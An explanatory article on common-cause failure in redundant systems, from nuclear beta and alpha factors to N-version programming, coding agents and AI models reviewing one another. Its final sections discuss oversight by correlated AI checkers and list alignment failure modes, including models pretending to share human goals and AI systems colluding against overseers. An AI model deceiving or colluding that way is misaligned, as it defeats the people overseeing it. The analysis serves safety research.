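In the 1980s, Fleming and other analysts extended the formula into the multiple Greek letter model. Here β is the probability that a failed unit shares the cause of its failure with at least one other unit, and γ is the probability that a failure shared with at least one other unit is shared with at least two. Groups of four units need a third parameter, δ, and larger groups need more. In a group of three, the probability that one cause disables all three units is βγQ. The probability that one cause disables only a given pair is ½β(1 − γ)Q, where the factor of ½ arises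 because each unit belongs to two pairs.

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1 as before, and γ = 0.5, the probability that one cause disables all three units is 5 × 10⁻⁴, half the beta-factor figure. If one working unit is enough, the beta-factor model therefore overstates the probability of system failure about twofold. But if the system needs two of the three units, any two failures disable it, and the probability of system failure is 1.5 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻³ under the beta-factor model. Assuming that a shared cause always disables every unit is therefore not always cautious.

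Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu proposed the alpha-factor model in 1987, and it became the most common choice in US nuclear studies. It starts from failure events instead of failed units. For a group of m units,

α_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of events in which exactly k units failed. In other words, α_k is the fraction of failure events that disabled exactly k units.

Suppose the records for groups of three pumps contain 100 failure events, of which 95 disabled one pump, three disabled two and two disabled all three. Then α₁ = 0.95, α₂ = 0.03 and α₃ = 0.02. Converting these to probabilities requires the number of failed pumps, which is 95 + 6 + 6 = 107. Six of the 107 failed in triple events, so if the plants test all three pumps together, 6/107 of each pump's failure probability comes from such events. With Q at 0.01, the probability that one cause disables all three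 is 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The same records give a β of 12/107, or 0.11, and a γ of 0.5, so the two models agree. The advantage of the alpha factors is mostly statistical, because they are estimated by counting events, so two pumps that fail from one mistake count as a single piece of evidence.

The records come from groups of different sizes, so analysts have to convert them to the size of the group they are studying. Degonish's data include an event in which two of four generators failed. Of the six possible pairs, one contains both failed units, four contain one, and one contains neither. An estimate for pairs therefore counts the event as one-sixth of a double failure and two-thirds of a single failure. Converting to a larger group is harder because, if both units of a pair failed, someone has to judge whether a third and a fourth would have failed too.

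### The share of core damage

Generic Issue 145 was the NRC's inquiry into whether plants should do more about common-cause failures. In 1992 NRC staff set the common-cause terms to zero in risk studies of five US plants and recalculated how often core damage would occur.

| Plant | Core damage per reactor-year | With shared failures set to zero | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 33.6% |
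| Sequoyah | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 19.9% |
| Peach Bottom | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 11.6% |
| Grand Gulf | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 41.2% |
| LaSalle | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 59.4% |

On average, shared failures made up about a third of the estimated frequency. Leaving them out would have made the estimates too low by a factor of 1.1 to 2.5. This is much less than the error for a single group of redundant units, because every plant can also suffer core damage in ways that do not depend on such a group failing. It also fits the Rasmussen team's expectation that shared failures would at most about double its results. The agreement is weak support, though, because the percentages depend on the ratios that analysts put into the five studies.

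The percentages also cover only some shared causes. The NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988), which Fleming and Mosleh helped to write, reserves the term "common-cause failure" for dependent failures whose causes the analyst has not included in the fault tree. A shared storage tank or electrical board appears in the tree separately, so it is not part of the third. At least four of the five figures also left out external events such as earthquakes. The staff acknowledged that the studies did not model every system or every common cause. But no plant could eliminate all the shared failures that were modeled, so the staff assumed that practical measures would remove half.

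The measures under discussion ranged from better information for plant owners to engineering reviews of the most important equipment, and would have cost up to $1.1 million per reactor. The NRC closed the issue in October 1999 without imposing new requirements. By then it had built a database of shared failures at US plants from 1980 to 1995 and offered it to the plants' owners, and it expected existing maintenance rules to address much of the remaining problem.

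### Defences against shared causes

Each defence removes some of the ways a fault can reach several units. Separation protects against fire and flood, diversity against design faults, and separate crews and procedures against human error.

O'Connor and Mosleh worked through an invented example with three pumps. Pumps 1 and 2 had the same room and the same maintenance crew. Pumps 1 and 3 had only an installation procedure in common. The two researchers assigned each cause a share of all pump failures and a chance of spreading to a second pump:

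- installation errors caused 15% of failures and spread in 0.7% of cases;
- maintenance errors caused 35% and spread in 3%;
- the surroundings caused 50% and spread in 5.7%.

Pumps 1 and 2 are exposed to the same maintenance errors and surroundings, so their shared fraction is 0.35 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.057, or about 0.039. For pumps 1 and 3 it is 0.15 × 0.007, or about 0.001. Moving a pump to another room and giving it to another crew makes a shared failure about 37 times less likely. The numbers are made up, but a designer could use this kind of calculation to compare defences, which a single borrowed β does not allow.

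Staggering tests and maintenance makes shared faults less likely and reveals them sooner. A technician who services one generator today and the other in two weeks is less likely to make the same mistake on both, and may discover a mistake before servicing the second. If a plant tests both generators on the same day each month, a fault that keeps both from starting goes unnoticed for about two weeks on average. If it alternates between them every two weeks, each generator still gets a monthly test, but the average falls to about one week.

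Tests can also miss common-cause failures. The NRC staff gave the example of motor-operated valves that work in a test but jam when there is a large pressure difference across them, as there might be in an accident. All the valves would pass the test and then fail when needed. The staff also suggested that owners watch the dates of failures. Independent failures should occur at random times, so a cluster suggests a common cause, which owners may be able to catch before it disables a whole group.

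*UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) reports that British analysts normally use the Unified Partial Method to set beta factors for the country's advanced gas-cooled reactors. The analyst scores a system's defences, such as separation and operator training, and adds the scores to get β. A well-separated system therefore gets a lower β than a crowded one, although the scores are largely a matter of judgement.

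### Estimates in 2026

US plants reported 32.8 common-cause failures a year from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020, according to Ma and colleagues. Complete failures, in which every unit in a group was lost, fell from five a year to one every two years. The decline doesn't show that β has fallen, because β is a ratio and independent failures may have become rarer too. The laboratory's next update will use records from 2011 to 2025, and Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new method to get meaningful estimates from so few events.

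The scarcity matters most for the causal alpha-factor method, which estimates a separate ratio for each of five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. The NRC wanted the method to judge how serious failings at particular plants were. When a failing could have affected a whole group of units, the agency raises the group's shared-failure probability, and NRC staff have found that this increase is often a substantial part of the failing's assessed risk. Plant owners objected that the ordinary alpha factors average over all causes, including those irrelevant to the case. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, for example, Ma and colleagues give an overall α₂ of 0.011, but 0.035 for environmental causes and 0.019 for human ones.

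Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), who work for EPRI and the reactor supplier Westinghouse, doubt in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* that the records can support such detail. The database allows only one cause per failure, but many failures have several. In one textbook case, a maintenance crew leaves a pump's control cabinet unsealed, a steam leak later fills the room, and humidity stops the pump. An analyst would probably record the humidity and omit the crew's mistake. The coding is also inconsistent. For one event, the shared record lists the cause as staff not following a procedure, while the records of the two individual failures list it as the procedure itself. Almost a third of the shared events from 2006 to 2020 involved instruments that had drifted out of tolerance, which may not have been functional failures.

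About a quarter of the method's estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning the 95th percentile is more than 20 times the median, and one in twenty have an error factor above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20 and ask experts for a replacement where an analysis needs one. Ma and colleagues also consider the causal estimates too uncertain for general use and, for now, prefer the estimates that separate pumps from valves and strainers. Since a regulator's laboratory and an industry body nearly agree, the case for using the causal estimates widely looks weak.

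Wishart and colleagues also question what belongs in the ratio. Extreme environmental stress, such as a mass of debris blocking a plant's water intake, has an α₂ of 0.219, about ten times the average. They argue that failures like these are not random and that analysts should model them as direct consequences of the debris or the storm. The Lewis group gave much the same advice in 1978, when it recommended starting from the causes. The change is sensible as long as analysts do build the separate models. Otherwise, removing these events from the ratio will lower the estimated risk without making the plants any safer.

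### Whether β only renames ignorance

A fair objection to β is that it explains nothing. An analyst who does not know how two pumps might fail together can still write down 0.05, perhaps because other pumps have failed together about that often, and the number then looks like a measurement despite that ignorance. The estimate can be too high or too low. NRC staff have warned that modelling uncertainties may lead analysts to overestimate shared failures and so distort decisions.

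But leaving β out is also a guess, because multiplying the failure probabilities assumes β = 0, which failure records clearly contradict for most redundant equipment. When β is stated, a reviewer can at least ask where it came from, compare it with the plant's own history, or double it to see whether the conclusion changes. The Lewis group had much less to check in the midpoint formula.

Even a rough β also sets a lower limit on the estimated chance that every unit fails. If a plant had three of Degonish's generators, multiplying their individual failure probabilities would give a 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ chance that none starts. With a β of 0.0087 and shared causes that always disable the whole group, the chance is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. Even if only a tenth of the shared failures extended to the third generator, the chance would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 200 times the product. Anyone claiming a much smaller figure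 would need evidence about shared causes.

The floor applies only within a group, and analysts form groups from similar components. The models' shared fraction is zero between an electric pump and a steam-driven one unless an analyst adds a specific common cause to the fault tree.

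## Whether different software and AI safeguards fail independently

Software is a good way to test whether separately built safeguards fail independently, because researchers can collect many separately written versions of one program and run each on a million inputs. Copies of a single program would not work for this test because they make the same mistake when they receive the same input, whereas two identical pumps usually wear out at different times. For redundant nuclear control units that run the same software, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, allow the beta factor, the fraction of a unit's failures that it shares with the other units, to be as high as 0.999.

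Protection against software faults therefore requires programs that differ. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting one another, and the system acts on the output that most of the programs produce. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. Analysts usually calculated the benefit by assuming the versions would fail independently.

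### The 1986 experiment

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They worked from the same specification and could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program.

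The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate how often this would happen if failures were independent, which comes to about 126 inputs. The excess was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

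About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Shared teaching does not explain these mistakes, because the common faults involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson also did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment.

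Writing the programs separately still helped. An average program failed on seven inputs in 10,000, while a majority vote among three failed on about four in 100,000, nearly 20 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on more than 600 times fewer inputs than a single program.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on what Avizienis called a "casual programming process". They thought the task was too small and the testing inadequate. In their own experiment, six teams removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of them was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (about 1990) that the UCLA group had counted identical faults rather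 than joint failures and had never tested for independence. Different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA group also ran only 1,000 test inputs, so few that six programs as dependent as those of 1986 would probably not have failed together even once.

The critics' concern about scale was reasonable, since students wrote the 1986 programs, which were a few hundred lines long. Knight and Leveson had also warned that the result might not extend to other applications. But the results of a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs were also inconsistent with independent failures. That experiment used a development method close to UCLA's, and John Kelly, one of the critics, took part.

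### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs with no common part or author can fail together. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on input x, if someone picks it at random from all the programs that programmers might write. Two programs picked independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

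P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the answer under independence. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. Nearly always, some inputs are harder than others, so separately written programs should on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. A particular pair may do better if its two programs happen to fail on different inputs.

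Suppose θ is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. The average program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.00599. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.00599², or 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001², or 2.5 × 10⁻³, which is about 70 times higher. A program that has failed was probably working on a hard input, so the chance that a second program also fails on that input is 42%, compared with 0.6% under independence.

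The error grows with the number of programs. If a system fails only when three programs all fail, the true probability in this example is about 5,800 times the product of the individual ones. Majority voting helps less, cutting the failure rate only from 0.6% to 0.5%, because on the hard inputs each program is as likely to be wrong as right, and so is the vote, however many programs take part. On any input that most programmers would get wrong, adding programs makes the vote less reliable.

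Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder case, in which no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail. A vote among five versions made failure about 100 times less likely than with one version, but it would have been more than 100,000 times less likely if the versions had failed independently. A designer would need 17 versions instead of five to get the failure probability below 10⁻⁹.

Their model assumes that all the programs come from the same population of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs developed by two different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of hard inputs:

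P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose two methods both have the failure rates in the example above, but the 1% of inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, and vice versa. The probability of joint failure is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, less than a third of the figure under independence. If the same inputs are hard for both, it is 70 times that figure, as before. The benefit of diversity depends on which inputs are hard for each method, and methods that differ on paper may still have the same hard inputs.

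Designers can seldom measure the covariance well enough to rely on it. US aviation regulators want critical systems to fail no more than about once in 10⁹ hours, or 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to justify it either.

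### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, systems in which a language model writes and tests code with little human help. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

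At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. One very unreliable program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about three-quarters of the expected figure, so the lower ratio than the tenfold excess of 1986 does not mean that the agents were more diverse than the students. Joint failures were 85 times as common as independence predicts among the Rust programs alone, and 155 times as common among the Pascal programs.

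Changing the language or the agent did little to make the programs fail on different inputs. Within each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs, so nearly all of the 429 recurred in every language. The usual mistake was again geometrical. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the triangle.

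Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake came from a hard part, since the specification was clear and the programs got the mathematics wrong. The specification was ambiguous for two other conditions, which involve angles. Working from one document may also lead everyone to similar errors, and there may be no published study of this, according to Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a blog post on these experiments. The models' overlapping training data is another possible cause that the experiment cannot isolate.

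Ron and colleagues tested voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and found that it reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Of these groups, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The groups that failed averaged 416 failures, close to the 419 inputs that caused failures in programs in every language. Voting had removed the failures unique to the one very bad program but not those caused by the shared mistake. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so on this task choosing the right agent would have prevented more failures than voting, but only if someone had known beforehand which agent to choose.

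### When one model checks another

Joint failure matters more when the second model is meant to catch the first one's mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to a model that writes software and another that reviews it. A flaw escapes if the first model makes it and the second misses it, and this happens more often than their separate rates imply if the same tasks are difficult for both. Ghanem proposes comparing the second model's miss rate on the first model's flaws with its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 10% of planted flaws but 40% of the first model's, four times as many flaws escape as a developer would expect from the planted ones.

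Goel and colleagues, whose work Ghanem summarises, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. They corrected for the agreement expected by chance, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and argued that this undermines using models to oversee other models.

Better models can therefore add less safety than their individual scores suggest. Suppose one model writes and another reviews its work. The writer makes errors in 10% of tasks and the reviewer misses a fifth of them, so 2% of tasks end with an undetected error. A new generation of models halves the writer's error rate to 5%, but the remaining errors are ones that both models tend to make. The reviewer now misses two-fifths of them, so 2% of tasks still end with an undetected error. These numbers are invented, but such a pattern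 would arise if, as Knight and Leveson suggested, ordinary testing catches the mistakes peculiar to one program and leaves the ones that many people make.

If models share errors because they learned from the same data, a checker that works differently should help, such as a mathematical proof or a program that applies fixed rules. If they share errors because the cases are difficult, a different checker may fail on them too. In tests of stacked checks on AI agents' actions, Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that checks of the same kind tended to miss the same cases, while checks of different kinds came closer to independence. Yang could not determine how much of the correlation was due to shared difficulty.

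Ghanem expects rule-based tools and proofs to restore independence only for the kinds of fault they cover. For example, a proof that a program meets its specification does not reveal errors in the specification. Human reviewers can also lose their independence if they read the model's verdict before forming their own. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models that write, defend and attack software fail together.

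### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend and avoid causing harm. Developers increasingly describe it as a matter of several imperfect protections. According to Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse. Dung and Mai asked whether the techniques that might serve as layers would fail under the same conditions. They considered seven such conditions, or failure modes:

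- cost: safety makes a system so expensive or weak that developers skip it;
- capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly;
- early deception: models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals;
- collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them;
- emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general;
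- hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- bad generalisation: a model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

They then judged seven techniques against this list, mostly by argument, with some support from published experiments.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Failure modes it avoids, in Dung and Mai's table |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | Cost, collusion |
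| AI feedback | An AI does the rating, guided by written rules | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | Cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | Early deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | All except early deception and bad generalisation |
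| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | All except cost and bad generalisation |

The three cheapest training methods, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this largely to their shared training process. Debate with representation engineering looks like the best pairing to them. The two share only bad generalisation, although nobody has shown that debate works in practice in a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few failure modes, but both are expensive, and companies that fear falling behind may not pay for them.

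Some of these judgements are shaky. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as free of early deception and collusion in their table, but write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from two failure modes to four. For Scientist AI, they mark capability jumps as unclear in the table but count them as a failure mode in the text. They call the analysis exploratory and their lists incomplete. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which may be more useful as extra layers because they do not depend on the training having worked.

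A larger difficulty is that Dung and Mai define a shared failure mode only as a condition under which each technique has a "non-negligible" chance of failing. Suppose the condition has a 1% chance of arising, and that two techniques otherwise each fail with probability 0.001. If each fails half the time when the condition holds, joint failure is 70 times as likely as independence predicts, as in the software example. If each instead fails 1% of the time when the condition holds, joint failure is 1.7 times as likely. Both cases would get the same mark in the table. The comparison can therefore suggest which combinations are worth testing, but it does not give the probability that the techniques fail together.

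The conditions can also last longer than a hard software input. A program that fails on one input may handle the next correctly. But if models learned to deceive early in training, every technique vulnerable to early deception would face the problem in each new model until developers changed their training methods.
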